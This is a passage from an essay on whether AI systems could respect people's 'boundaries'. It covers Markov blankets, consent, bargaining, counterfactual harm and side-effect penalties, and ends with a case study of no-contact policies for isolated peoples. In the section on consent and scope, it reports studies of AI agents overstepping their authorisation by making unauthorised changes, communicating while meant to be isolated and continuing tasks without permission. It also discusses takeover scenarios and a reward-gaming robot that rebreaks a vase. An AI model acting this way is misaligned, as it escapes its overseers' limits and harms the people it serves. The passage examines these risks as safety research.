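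In the discussion beneath Lakin's post, a reader asked which of several acts would count as piercing a boundary, and davidad replied case by case. In his view, ordinary speech doesn't count, even if it distracts you, but a sound that damages your hearing does. Filling the space around your house with concrete while you are inside probably counts, because in the model people can walk out into the street. If you were already a prisoner, the concrete wouldn't change the model's accuracy. Destroying all your food sources almost surely doesn't count, so davidad would add a short list of things an AI must positively maintain, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. He was least satisfied with how the concept handles advertising, which he called a weak point. Familiar kinds of advertisement fit the model, though he thinks they are already pretty bad. He suggested perhaps forbidding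 superhuman systems to communicate with people at all.

Another reader suspected that every precise definition would either leave easy ways to torture or destroy someone without crossing the boundary, or enclose so much that people would cross each other's boundaries all the time. If a man claimed his entire state as his membrane and everyone respected it, he would be perfectly safe, but nobody could speak to him. A third participant answered that this was an unproven guess about all possible definitions. Davidad's own definition is open to the first objection, as the case of the food shows, and he accepts this by listing food separately.

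The same discussion produced a good test of whether boundaries can be defined without preferences. A virus usually enters a cell without breaking through the membrane, because the cell lets it in much as it lets in nutrients. A definition that leaves out what the cell wants therefore needs another way to tell the two apart. Critch's definition suggests one, since nutrients keep the cell's decision rule going and the virus ends it. But this works only where survival is at stake, so it wouldn't distinguish a welcome teacher from a cult recruiter if the pupils of both stayed healthy.

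### Can a boundary follow someone who moves?

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that seemed to rule out defining boundaries as Markov blankets. Suppose each variable in a model records what is at a certain spot on a hillside at a certain moment. A shepherd comes to a fork in the path. If he hears a wolf on the right he will go left, and otherwise he will go right. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, so it has to enclose the same places and times whichever way he goes. A blanket around only the left-hand path misses him whenever he goes right, and one around both paths also contains a good deal of empty hillside. Waiting to see which way he goes doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the whole model, before anyone learns the values of its variables.

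One could use variables that follow the shepherd around, but Demski thought this would assume the answer, because a model with such a variable has already identified the shepherd without using a Markov blanket.

John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow, since any variable will do if knowing it makes one part of the world independent of another. Demski accepted that his argument had assumed a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model, and he changed the title to say so. Wentworth still thought the simplest version of the idea lacked an account of where the agent is, because anyone who knew which variables formed the blanket would presumably already know the agent's location. Demski disagreed, because the temperature of a person's skin is a valid variable wherever the skin is, and knowing that such variables form a blanket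 doesn't tell you where the person is. But he thought a question remained about causes. Critch needs them to tell what comes in from what goes out, and variables that track a moving body may not form a simple chain of cause and effect. Critch's scheme partly avoids this problem because each of its four variables can be any function of the state of the whole world, so it can move with the person.

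In an exchange Lakin published as *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski said he knew of no framework that worked but saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist. Three other researchers told Lakin they strongly disagreed with the criticism.

Later work shows that a program can follow moving boundaries, at least in simple systems. Beck and Ramstead wrote an algorithm that tracks many small elements and labels each one, at each moment, as inside an object, part of its boundary or outside it. Because the labels can change, the algorithm can follow an object that moves or exchanges matter with its surroundings. It selects the division that gives the simplest account of how the elements behave. It correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle (a desk toy with a row of swinging steel balls), a burning fuse and a simulated cell. The fuse is the best analogy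 for a person, because a flame keeps its identity while it burns through new material, and people also replace much of the matter in their bodies as they live. All three systems are far simpler than a person, and a village is more complicated still.

### Maps, cups and people

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets famous outside statistics by using them to explain what separates a living thing from its environment. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston and his followers treat a feature of a statistical model as if it were a real boundary in the world. Which blankets a researcher finds depends on the model they choose. If one researcher models a village person by person and another models it household by household, they will find different blankets, and neither will have made a mistake.

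Even researchers who use Friston's approach have accepted part of this. Beck and Ramstead say that finding a Markov blanket shows only that one could divide the system there. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) separates the mathematical concept, which has no physical meaning, from the claim that a blanket is the physical surface of a thing. Its example is a cup, whose blanket consists of its wall, rim and handle. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use blankets to identify what deserves protection, because both the cup and the person drinking from it have one.

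The mathematics also doesn't determine which side of the blanket to protect. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from past interactions to actions, and an environment as a function from past interactions to observations. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) uses conditions very similar to Critch's, under which an agent and its environment affect each other only through "ports", but it applies them at a boundary and scale that the modeller has already chosen.

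Davidad can largely accept Bruineberg's criticism. He says his boundaries divide up a model rather than physical space, and he intends people to help build the model so that they can make sure it contains humans. The criticism is more serious for the hope that a misaligned AI would find the right boundaries by itself. Such an AI would use its own model of the world, which might divide more naturally into cells, cities or patterns of trade than into persons.

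In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) tried to find agents in unlabelled data without defining an agent for the program in advance. He simulated several simple machines in a shared environment and recorded every variable. His program grouped variables that carried information about each other, then checked whether each group had an approximate Markov blanket, since he thinks every real boundary leaks. If the check failed, the program tried again with fewer groups. It had trouble telling individuals apart. It soon merged machines that interacted or shared resources into a single agent. It also merged machines that did exactly the same thing, so separate solar panels responding to the same sunlight would count as one.

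Zarncke also warns that the method fails when it can't observe enough of an agent's internal state, and that we certainly can't look inside humans. This weakens Critch's claim that boundaries are easier to observe than preferences. The formula for infiltration contains V, the state of the inside, so to calculate it exactly an AI would have to know what was going on in people's heads. Reading that directly from their brains would be exfiltration, so an AI could keep the rule only by estimating.

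Both Zarncke's work and *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* (2026) separate the agent from the world before addressing what it wants. The latter defines an agent's goals as events that it expects to happen, but only if it acts to bring them about. This supports Critch's view that boundaries come before preferences in the order of explanation, though an AI that cared about people might need to know both.

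### Boundaries within boundaries

A person is made of cells with their own membranes, and belongs to a family, a town and perhaps a nation. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use Markov blankets to argue that the mind also has boundaries at several scales, some of which include things outside the body. A blind man's cane is a plausible example. If they are right, an AI that took the cane without touching the man might still have crossed a boundary of his mind.

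Some boundaries also lack sharp edges. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) replaces the usual division into inside and outside with a quantity that varies continuously through space, so separation from the surroundings is a matter of degree. This seems realistic, but it makes a rule against crossing boundaries harder to apply, because an AI approaching a person would have no particular point at which to stop.

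People's boundaries also change over time. In the comments on Critch's essay, a reader asked when a baby, which begins inside its mother, acquires its own boundary, and how to describe someone who gradually loses the power to act while dying. The same reader pointed out that two people locked in a tiny closet have almost no personal space but still have to get along. This reader would choose boundaries to suit the situation and the goal, whereas Critch hopes to discover them. Lawmakers already choose many boundaries, for instance when they set an age at which children may refuse medical treatment.

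A contributor to the discussion of davidad's aims thought that both approaches had a place. The boundary needed to keep a body alive might be much the same for any observer. But property and the authority of a town vary with local law and custom, and there an AI could adopt the boundaries people already recognise. Those boundaries already cover who owns what, though people dispute many of them.

For a people, the hardest choice is between the boundary of the group and those of its members. An AI that respects only the group's boundary will not intervene when a dictator takes over inside it, as in the earlier example of the simulated world. Respecting only the members' boundaries can fail too. Suppose an AI never touches or speaks to anyone in a fishing village but builds a high wall around each house at night, with food and water inside. This leaves every villager's skin intact but destroys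 the village, which consisted largely of what its inhabitants did together.

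## What would a rule against crossing boundaries forbid and allow?

An AI that knew exactly where the boundary lay around every person, home and village would still have to work out what respecting those boundaries required. Crossing a boundary is not always wrong, as when a surgeon cuts through a patient's skin, and a factory can ruin a village without sending anyone across its border.

### Consent to one thing

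The surgeon may cut because the patient has agreed to the operation. Consent opens a boundary, but usually only for a particular purpose. Critch gives the example of an electrician repairing the wiring in your house. Normally you decide most of what changes in your home. Once you let the electrician in, the agreed repairs become the new boundary, because they are the only way the electrician is supposed to affect your life. The electrician may not sneak back to unplug your heater, even to prevent a fault, or rig your thermostat to email your mother from your account, even if the message only asks her to bring some wire cutters. But you wouldn't complain to the company if the electrician overheard you discussing a television series and joked about it, even though the joke isn't part of the repairs.

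A job's *scope* covers what the worker may affect, and sometimes what the worker should think about. Critch would like AIs to have both a goal and a scope, and to look only within the scope for ways to reach the goal. Critch thinks combining the two into a single score would be a mistake. A large enough gain on the goal could then make up for leaving the scope.

Today's AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for people, often do more than they are authorised to do. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents can finish each task within their permissions but would find it useful to go further, for instance by opening extra data or continuing after they should have stopped. That usefulness can lead agents to overstep even without an attacker. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 leading models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of their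 attempts at office tasks. They also did so in 12.8% of the attempts that achieved the goal, and a user who checked only whether the job was done would have missed those changes.

More serious cases have occurred outside such tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have been isolated. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, among other faults, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026).

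Someone had given each of these agents a job, but after a takeover people would have agreed to nothing, so an AI that respected their boundaries would start with no permission to cross them.

### A home to walk away to

Consent means little if people can't afford to refuse. What each party gets if bargaining fails is its *fallback point*, which game theorists call the disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their fallback points. Suppose a farmer and a mining company can make $100,000 a year by working together. If the farmer would make F thousand dollars alone and the company C thousand, and both care only about the money, Nash's solution gives the farmer, in thousands of dollars:

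(100 + F − C) / 2

If the farmer could make $20,000 alone and the company nothing, the farmer gets $60,000. But suppose the company can threaten to poison the farmer's well if they don't reach a deal, which would leave the farmer $60,000 worse off than having nothing. The farmer's share then falls to $20,000 for the same work, without the company having to carry out the threat.

Nash recognised in 1953 that what people get without a deal can depend on what happens during the negotiation. Critch concludes that this fallback point needs protection, which many people get from their homes. As long as others mind their own business and don't threaten to attack, anyone can end a negotiation by going home. Where there is no physical barrier, Critch looks for a social convention. Failing that, Critch asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which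 of them they would be. This last suggestion is less reassuring when one party is a superintelligence, because it already knows it is the stronger one.

A superintelligence might want nothing that people could sell. People would then have nothing to bargain with and would be left permanently with their fallback, which is what they have without a deal. An AI that practises non-interference promises not to make that fallback worse.

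### Honest people who want paperclips

Protecting people's homes doesn't settle who gets everything else. Carlsmith raises this question by imagining a sect of law-abiding people who love paperclips, are kind to their neighbours, and keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their backyards. Someone who wants to stop them has a meddling preference, just like someone who wants to stop a neighbour from collecting stamps or listening to noise music. Carlsmith argues that utilitarianism is full of such preferences, because it ranks states of the whole world, which includes everyone's backyard. In theory, a utilitarian with enough power would redirect the stamp collector's time, and eventually the atoms in the collector's body, to uses that utilitarianism ranks higher.

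The sect grows powerful because its members are cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than other people. Their trades are voluntary and fully informed, and make everyone else richer too. Carlsmith thinks they could turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips without violating anybody's boundaries, since distant galaxies don't meaningfully belong to humanity. He still thinks the waste would be a catastrophe, but losing those galaxies would be like losing a race to settle empty land, which doesn't justify the force people may use against an invader.

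This seems right if the galaxies are unclaimed and there is no duty to share them. Someone who accepts Locke's condition that people must leave enough, and as good, for others could object that the sect has taken nearly everything. But the sect's neighbours have more than they started with, so the objector has to appeal to what the neighbours could have had.

Carlsmith stresses that he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs would behave like the sect. An AI that gained its power through a takeover would already have crossed many boundaries, and even if it then left people alone, it would still be keeping what it gained by crossing them.

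### Persuasion

Almost any conversation changes somebody, so a strict rule against altering people would forbid talking to them. Critch notes that there are good rules for changing beliefs, such as Bayes' theorem, a formula for how far new evidence should shift them. We have nothing comparable for preferences. People pick up many of their preferences from those around them without much thought. A rule that stopped this would end most friendships, and Critch suspects that picking up preferences this way also helps people to cooperate.

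One common test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the person using it explained what they were doing. A doctor can say, "I'm telling you your blood pressure so that you'll take these pills," and the patient still has the same reason to take them. If a shop keeps sweets at toddlers' eye level so that the toddlers will nag their parents, it might sell fewer sweets if it put up a sign saying so.

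This test is less useful for a superintelligence, which could mislead people just by choosing which truths to tell them. It might know which of a thousand true remarks would end a particular marriage, make that remark, and still be able to explain openly why it did. The electrician's joke is harmless partly because the electrician doesn't know what effects it will have. An AI that could foresee the effects of everything it said could never make an idle remark, so if it wanted to leave people alone, it would do best to say very little to them.

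### Smoke, heat and small risks

Other crossings are by-products of ordinary work. Nozick pictured a person's rights as a line around them, and asked whether others must stay outside it or may cross it if they pay compensation. He thought that letting anyone cross and pay would leave people living in fear, because you would dread having your arm broken even if you knew you'd be paid for it. It would also let people who crossed the line pay only enough to cover the damage, rather than a price the owner would have accepted. But a ban on every crossing would end nearly all industry, so Nozick would have allowed pollution when the people who gained from it would pay enough to compensate the people it hurt. An airport, for example, could pay the people living under its flight paths.

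Heat might be the most important pollutant an AI produces. If an AI used about sixty times as much energy on Earth as humanity does now, it would add about 1% to the heat the Earth absorbs. Because the heat the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, this would warm it by about a quarter of 1%, or roughly 0.7°C, before any further warming from effects such as melting ice. Somebody has to choose a limit, because a ban on any extra heat would stop the AI from running even one machine, and a ban only on lethal heat would let it slowly melt the ice caps. The limit has to cover all AIs together, since ten of them each adding 0.7°C would be a disaster.

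Small risks are similar. Nozick found it hard to see how a theory of rights could set a principled threshold for how unlikely a harm must be before people may risk causing it. Suppose each of an AI's rocket launches had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing any given person. That risk would seem negligible to each person, but with eight billion people on Earth, each launch would kill eight on average. At a thousand launches a day, each person would face about a 1-in-2,700 chance of death every year, and nearly three million people would die annually. So the AI would have to limit the total risk it imposed on each person as well as the risk from each launch. People accept some danger from traffic partly because they also drive or buy goods delivered by road. People whom the AI left alone would get nothing in return for the danger from its rockets.

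### Fair trades that people don't understand

Carlsmith's sect makes only fully informed trades, but a superintelligence would often know far more than the people it traded with. Around 1900, agents for land and coal companies bought the mineral rights under farms in eastern Kentucky, sometimes for as little as fifty cents an acre. The farmers kept the surface and expected tunnels at most. Decades later, mining companies had machines that could strip the whole surface away, and in 1956 the state's highest court ruled that the old deeds allowed this. Voters amended the state constitution in 1988 to protect the landowners. When the farmers signed, neither side could easily have imagined such machines, but a superintelligence making a similar offer might already have designed them.

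Trades can also add up to a result that none of the sellers wanted. Each family in a village might gladly sell its field for twice what it thought the field was worth, leaving the last family with no neighbours and no school. Anyone who sells their home also has less to fall back on, and so less power to refuse the next offer. An AI could reduce these dangers by leasing land for short periods instead of buying it, or by refusing to buy some things at any price, just as the law doesn't let people sell themselves into slavery.

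### Cruelty inside the boundary

Liberal societies forbid some acts even in private. Carlsmith says that nobody may torture a child, even at home, and thinks the same should apply to anyone who abuses digital minds on a home computer. People who step in to stop such cruelty cross the abuser's boundary to protect the victim's. Carlsmith argues that this is a much narrower exception than a licence to improve other people's lives. To make readers sympathise with intervention, Yudkowsky wrote a story about aliens that eat their own conscious children. Aliens that merely used all their resources to make paperclips wouldn't have had the same effect.

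But boundaries alone don't tell us what counts as cruelty. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that parents tell children what to eat, make them go to school and have them vaccinated. An observer who only counted boundary crossings would struggle to tell this from abuse. Most of us would say the difference is that abuse harms the child, so we also need to know what harm is.

### Harm compared with what?

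On the most widely accepted account, an act harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. Let U be how well a person fares after the act, and U₀ how well the same person would have fared if the agent had taken some default action instead. The expected harm is the average of:

max(0, U₀ − U)

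They give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A harsh drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. But the mild drug harms nobody, while the harsh drug harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without it. Doctors strongly prefer the mild drug, but an agent that looked only at survival rates would rate the two drugs equally.

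The answer depends on the default action with which we compare the AI's behaviour, and Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it. In a drug trial the default might be giving a placebo, and in a negligence case it might be normal medical care. An AI that kept people alive in a shelter under a darkened sky would have harmed them terribly compared with a world without the AI, but helped them compared with a world in which it had killed them.

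Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also compare what happens with a default, and they think it is an advantage that people can disagree about the default. Two people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may have different defaults in mind. The paper also discusses a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone there. The refugees would have died anyway, so simply comparing outcomes would show no harm. The paper's definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, which makes it clear that the bomb killed the refugees. This would matter if several AIs were competing for the Earth, because an AI that took it could otherwise excuse itself by saying a rival would have done the same.

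Simple comparisons can also form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with an invented example about tuberculosis, in which the possible outcomes are ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure with no side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
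| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. An AI that changed people's lives in stages, and compared each stage only with the one before, could therefore leave most of them worse off than when it began. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare averages, which can't produce a cycle like this. (In this example, all three averages are 3.5.) But averages allow large gains for some people to outweigh serious injuries to others, something boundaries are supposed to prevent.

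### What counts as doing nothing?

AI researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to prevent side effects. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its way, because breaking the vase doesn't lower its reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the world moved further from a *baseline* state. They tested several baselines in simple simulated worlds.

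If the baseline was the world as it was at the start, the robot tried to prevent irreversible changes that it wasn't causing. In a simulated restaurant, it took a dish of sushi off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline was what would have happened if the robot had never acted, the robot earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off the belt, then put the vase back on to break, because it would have broken without the robot's help. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, while also counting the action's later effects.

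| Baseline | What a superintelligence might do |
|---|---|
| The world when the AI started | Stop people from changing anything, as if they lived in a museum |
| The world if the AI had never acted | Cure a plague, then kill the people it had saved |
| The world if the AI did nothing at this moment | Darken the Earth by letting go of its controls |

The last row applies to an AI that already controls systems people depend on. For example, it might have to keep steering the parts of a Dyson shell to let sunlight reach the Earth. If it stopped steering, it would have done nothing by this standard, even though the Earth could lose its sunlight.

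The researchers also had to decide how to measure distance from the baseline. A robot that only checks whether it could return to the baseline would treat breaking a hundred vases as no worse than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead measured how much harder an action made it to reach each possible state of the world, and took the average. *Attainable utility preservation*, a related method, penalises actions that change the AI's ability to achieve a varied set of other goals. Both methods measure what the AI could still do, which is a poor guide to what people have lost. A superintelligence that could rebuild a village exactly might count demolishing it as a small, reversible change.

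*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, concluded that even defining low impact remained difficult. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds that the original version of attainable utility preservation gives no principled way to set the penalty's size and no guarantee about how often an AI will break its limits.

Later work on harm still depends on someone choosing a baseline. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares how experts do with an AI's advice with how they would have done alone, which is a sensible baseline for that task. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the proportion of people whom one action harms relative to another, and notes that this can be large even when people benefit on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how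 to estimate, from an AI's behaviour, how much harm it believes its decisions cause relative to a baseline decision.

Some researchers hope that boundaries could provide the default, in which nobody controls what happens inside anyone else's boundary and people take on further duties by agreement. This would explain why a doctor who ignores a patient's heart attack harms the patient, while a passing farmer who doesn't know how to help does not.

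For a superintelligence, the corresponding default might be the world as it would have been if the AI had left for another star on its first day. That standard is fairly clear for people alive at the time. But the AI's presence would soon change which people were born, like the drive to the supermarket in MacAskill and Mogensen's argument. After a few generations, none of the people on Earth would have existed if the AI had left, so it could make all of them miserable without making any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. To protect them, the default would have to be a fixed standard, such as enough sunlight to grow food, a climate people can live in, and no violence from the AI.

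## What has happened to isolated peoples under no-contact policies?

Around 200 small groups, nearly all of them in the Amazon rainforest, avoid outsiders and have no lasting relationship with them. They live by hunting, fishing and gardening, inside states that could easily overrun them. Several governments have adopted *no-contact policies*, which forbid outsiders to approach such a people unless that people seeks contact. These policies are the closest human precedent for a superintelligence that spares people by leaving them alone, and they have been in place long enough to have results.

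### Why Brazil stopped making contact

For decades Brazil's government went looking for isolated peoples. In the 1970s it found the village of Bina Matis, whose memories appear in *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a survey by Survival International, which campaigns for such peoples. A plane dropped machetes and blankets, and then officials from Funai, Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs, hung knives and pans along a trail. When the Matis visited the officials' camp, they caught pneumonia. By the mid-1990s more than two thirds of the Matis had died.

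People who have never met measles or influenza have no immunity to them, so nearly everyone falls ill at once and nobody is left to find food or look after the children. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*, a paper on the Covid-19 pandemic, lists what several peoples lost to disease:

| People | Period | Share of the population lost |
|---|---|---|
| Munduruku | 1875–1956 | 93% |
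| Kaingang of São Paulo | 1912–1956 | 92.7% |
| Nambikwara | 1948–1956 | 90% |
| Asurini | 1953–1962 | 81.5% |
| Xokleng of Santa Catarina | 1941–1943 | 73.5–82.3% |
| Karajá | 1940–1956 | 75% |

A single epidemic was usually less deadly than this. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, gathered records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies and found that on average an epidemic killed 25% of the population within a year. But the epidemics kept coming, about seven years apart on average and more often just after contact. If six average ones struck the same people, with no births in between, the share left alive would be:

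0.75⁶ ≈ 18%

In 1981 Sydney Possuelo of Funai organised an expedition to the Arara people. He took doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter, and remembers thinking, "I won't let a single Indian die." Disease still spread, and people died. In 1987 a meeting of Brazilian specialists concluded that they were often leading the peoples they contacted to their deaths, and that year Brazil became the first country to adopt a no-contact policy. Possuelo set up Funai's department for isolated peoples and led it for many years. Peru, Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador later adopted similar policies.

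Soares worries that a powerful helper might ruin the people it means to help. Funai's staff chose restraint because they had seen this happen in their own work, where even the best help they could offer was killing people.

### How the rule works

Indigenous peoples in Brazil have an original right to their land, and an isolated people doesn't have to come forward to claim it. Once Funai has evidence that isolated people may be present, such as hunting trails or abandoned houses, it can close the area to everyone except official protection teams. Permanent recognition takes much longer, and for the Uneiuxi territory it took 41 years.

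*Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (Oliveira, 2026) describes how Funai's teams search on foot for traces of isolated groups without approaching them, study satellite images, and run health checkpoints on the way in. The teams keep plans ready in case a group approaches, but they run no aid projects for people in isolation. The policy towards those people is almost pure non-interference, and falls short of it only because the state also has to police everyone else.

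Peru passed a law to protect isolated peoples in 2006, but it still allows drilling, logging or mining in their reserves if the government judges this to be in the national interest. *Isolated tribes* (Feather, 2015) reports that the state had opened to gas companies roughly a third of the area it set aside for the Yora people. In late October 2026 a government commission again refused to enlarge the Madre de Dios reserve, which covers about 8,300 square kilometres (Sierra Praeli, 2026, *Perú*). The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has an open case against Peru over the peoples who live there. They include the Mashco Piro, who number around 750 and are probably the largest isolated people in the world, according to *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory* (Heath, 2026).

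India has no national policy on isolated peoples, but a 1956 regulation bans outsiders from tribal reserves in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands unless they have official permission. One reserve is North Sentinel Island, about 60 square kilometres of forest in the Bay of Bengal, where the ban extends five nautical miles out to sea. The authorities watch the island from a distance and call their approach "eyes on, hands off".

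### Keeping everyone else out

A state that adopts a no-contact policy commits only itself to staying away, so someone still has to protect isolated peoples from loggers, gold miners, drug traffickers and missionaries. Henry Shue called this kind of obligation the duty to protect.

Indigenous neighbours do much of the work of protecting isolated peoples' land. In Arariboia, a territory in north-eastern Brazil, the Guajajara share the forest with isolated members of the Awá people. About a decade ago, some of the Guajajara formed a patrol, which uses drones, motorcycles and radio posts. It has closed 70 of the 72 illegal logging roads that existed at the time. Loggers and others have killed six of its members. In the Javari Valley, farther west, an alliance of Indigenous organisations runs a surveillance team of 119 people. In Peru, a local Indigenous federation runs five guard posts around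 Madre de Dios.

Brazil also pays government teams to do this, though Survival International says they are drastically short of resources. Their support depends on who holds office. Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, cut funding for the protection of Indigenous land. Critics quoted in PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* say governments give isolated peoples low priority because they don't vote and other people want their land.

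India's treatment of the Sentinelese and the Shompen shows how much the value of the land matters. The 1956 regulation covers both peoples. The government guards North Sentinel, where nobody has found much to extract. But on Great Nicobar, where the mostly isolated Shompen live, it plans to build a port, an airport, a military base and a city, citing national security and the island's strategic position. The project would bring 650,000 settlers. Thirty-nine genocide scholars wrote to the government in 2024 that the project would amount to genocide of the Shompen. Survival International knows of only two isolated groups whose land faces no immediate threat, including the Sentinelese.

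### Who is counting

Survival International counts at least 196 isolated peoples and groups in ten countries: 188 in South America, six in Asia and two in the Pacific. It puts 124 of them in Brazil. Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, has 115 records of isolated groups there, but it has confirmed only 29 and is still studying the other 86.

The totals depend partly on whether one counts groups or whole peoples. Survival International counts every group separately in Brazil, as Funai does, but elsewhere it counts whole peoples, so the several groups of Mashco Piro count as one. A campaigning organisation also has reason to include doubtful cases, because a group that nobody records gets no protection, while a state has reason to be slow to confirm groups, because each confirmed group can close a forest to business.

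According to Survival International, logging, mining and other businesses threaten 96% of uncontacted groups, drug gangs more than 30%, and missionaries about one in six. It warns that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, said in Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world’s 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) that he didn't have enough information to endorse that forecast. His caution seems right because, although the threats are well documented, nobody knows how many people are in these groups, which makes it very hard to predict when they might disappear.

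### The Sentinelese and the tsunami

In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, carried off an elderly couple and four children from North Sentinel. The couple soon died of disease in Port Blair. Portman sent the children home with presents, and they may have carried infections back with them. From the 1960s Indian officials visited the island to leave gifts, and in 1991 some islanders waded out and took coconuts from the visitors' hands. The government ended these visits later in the 1990s.

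On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean that killed more than 200,000 people. North Sentinel lay in its path. Within days an Indian helicopter flew over to look for survivors, and islanders shot arrows at it. The crew took this to mean that the Sentinelese were alive and did not want visitors. The earthquake had also raised the island by a metre or more, which left part of the reef dry and spoiled some of the islanders' shallow fishing grounds. India left the islanders to deal with the damage themselves.

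The Sentinelese evidently survived the 2004 tsunami as a people, since they were still defending their beaches years later. In 2006 they killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. But nobody outside the island knows how many Sentinelese the tsunami drowned, or whether food was short afterwards. Census workers, looking from a distance, saw 39 people in 2001 and 15 in 2011, but those figures may reflect little more than who was on the beach. The case may be a success for leaving people alone, as it is often described, but observers in a helicopter could hardly have told if the disaster had killed a third of the islanders.

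### The people who came out at Xinane

In June 2014 a few young people walked out of the forest near Simpatia, an Ashaninka village in far western Brazil. They belonged to the Txapanawa, a group of about 40 who had moved from Peru, probably to escape drug traffickers. Funai had kept a post nearby on the Xinane stream but withdrew in 2011 after traffickers overran it.

The visitors told interpreters who spoke a related language that outsiders had killed many of their older relatives in attacks. They wanted tools, and took machetes and clothes from the village. Several caught influenza, and a medical team treated them before they went back to the forest. The group later settled near the reopened post. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016) mentions early reports of respiratory infections, but adds that Brazil's government was calling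 this the first contact without any deaths. It also reports that satellite images showed the area the group cleared for gardens shrinking since 2008, a warning that everyone had missed.

The rule against approaching the Txapanawa held until they initiated contact themselves, but it had not protected them from the people who shot their relatives. Survival International argues that when violence drives people out of the forest, their contact is no more voluntary than contact made at gunpoint.

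### The last man of Tanaru

From the 1970s, loggers and ranchers moved into the forest around Tanaru, in the state of Rondônia, and probably massacred a small people who lived there. One man survived and lived alone for more than two decades, hunting, growing vegetables and, for unknown reasons, digging deep holes inside his huts. Funai tried to make contact, and in 2005 he badly wounded one of its men with an arrow. Its staff then stopped trying, though they sometimes left tools and seeds where he might find them.

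Funai guarded about 8,000 hectares (80 square kilometres) for him alone, or about nine millionths of Brazil's area. Christiano guesses that humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on kindness, and Brazil's government exceeded that share here, at least in land.

In August 2022 a Funai official found the man dead in his hammock, with bright feathers arranged around him. He had died of natural causes. Nobody had learned his name, his language or what his people called themselves. Landowners soon pressed their claims to the territory.

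The policy protected him as intended. He had made his wishes about as clear as anyone can without a shared language, and he got many years of what he seems to have wanted. But the policy came too late for his people, so he lived those years without a family.

### Should doctors make the first move?

The American anthropologists Walker and Hill (2015), in *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in the journal *Science*, proposed that governments replace no-contact policies with planned contact. Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* summarises the editorial, and their other papers fill in the reasoning:

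1. Loggers, miners and traffickers will sooner or later reach every isolated people.
2. Contact by accident is the most dangerous kind, because nobody has brought a doctor.
3. If a team brings medicine and food and stays long enough, almost nobody has to die.
4. People stay isolated mainly because they fear massacre and slavery. Once they feel safe, they want steel tools and company.

The third claim has some evidence behind it. Walker and colleagues found that epidemics became less deadly over the twentieth century. Their model gives a death rate of 24% for a contact in 1963 and 10% for one in 2015. Deaths could be much rarer with constant care. One person died when missionaries and anthropologists treated a band of 25 Aché people in Paraguay in 1978, and none of the 35 other Aché living with a missionary family from 1979 died as a result of contact. But the same paper reports that dozens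 of Yora in Peru died within a few weeks after the missionaries who had nursed them for up to six months went on leave.

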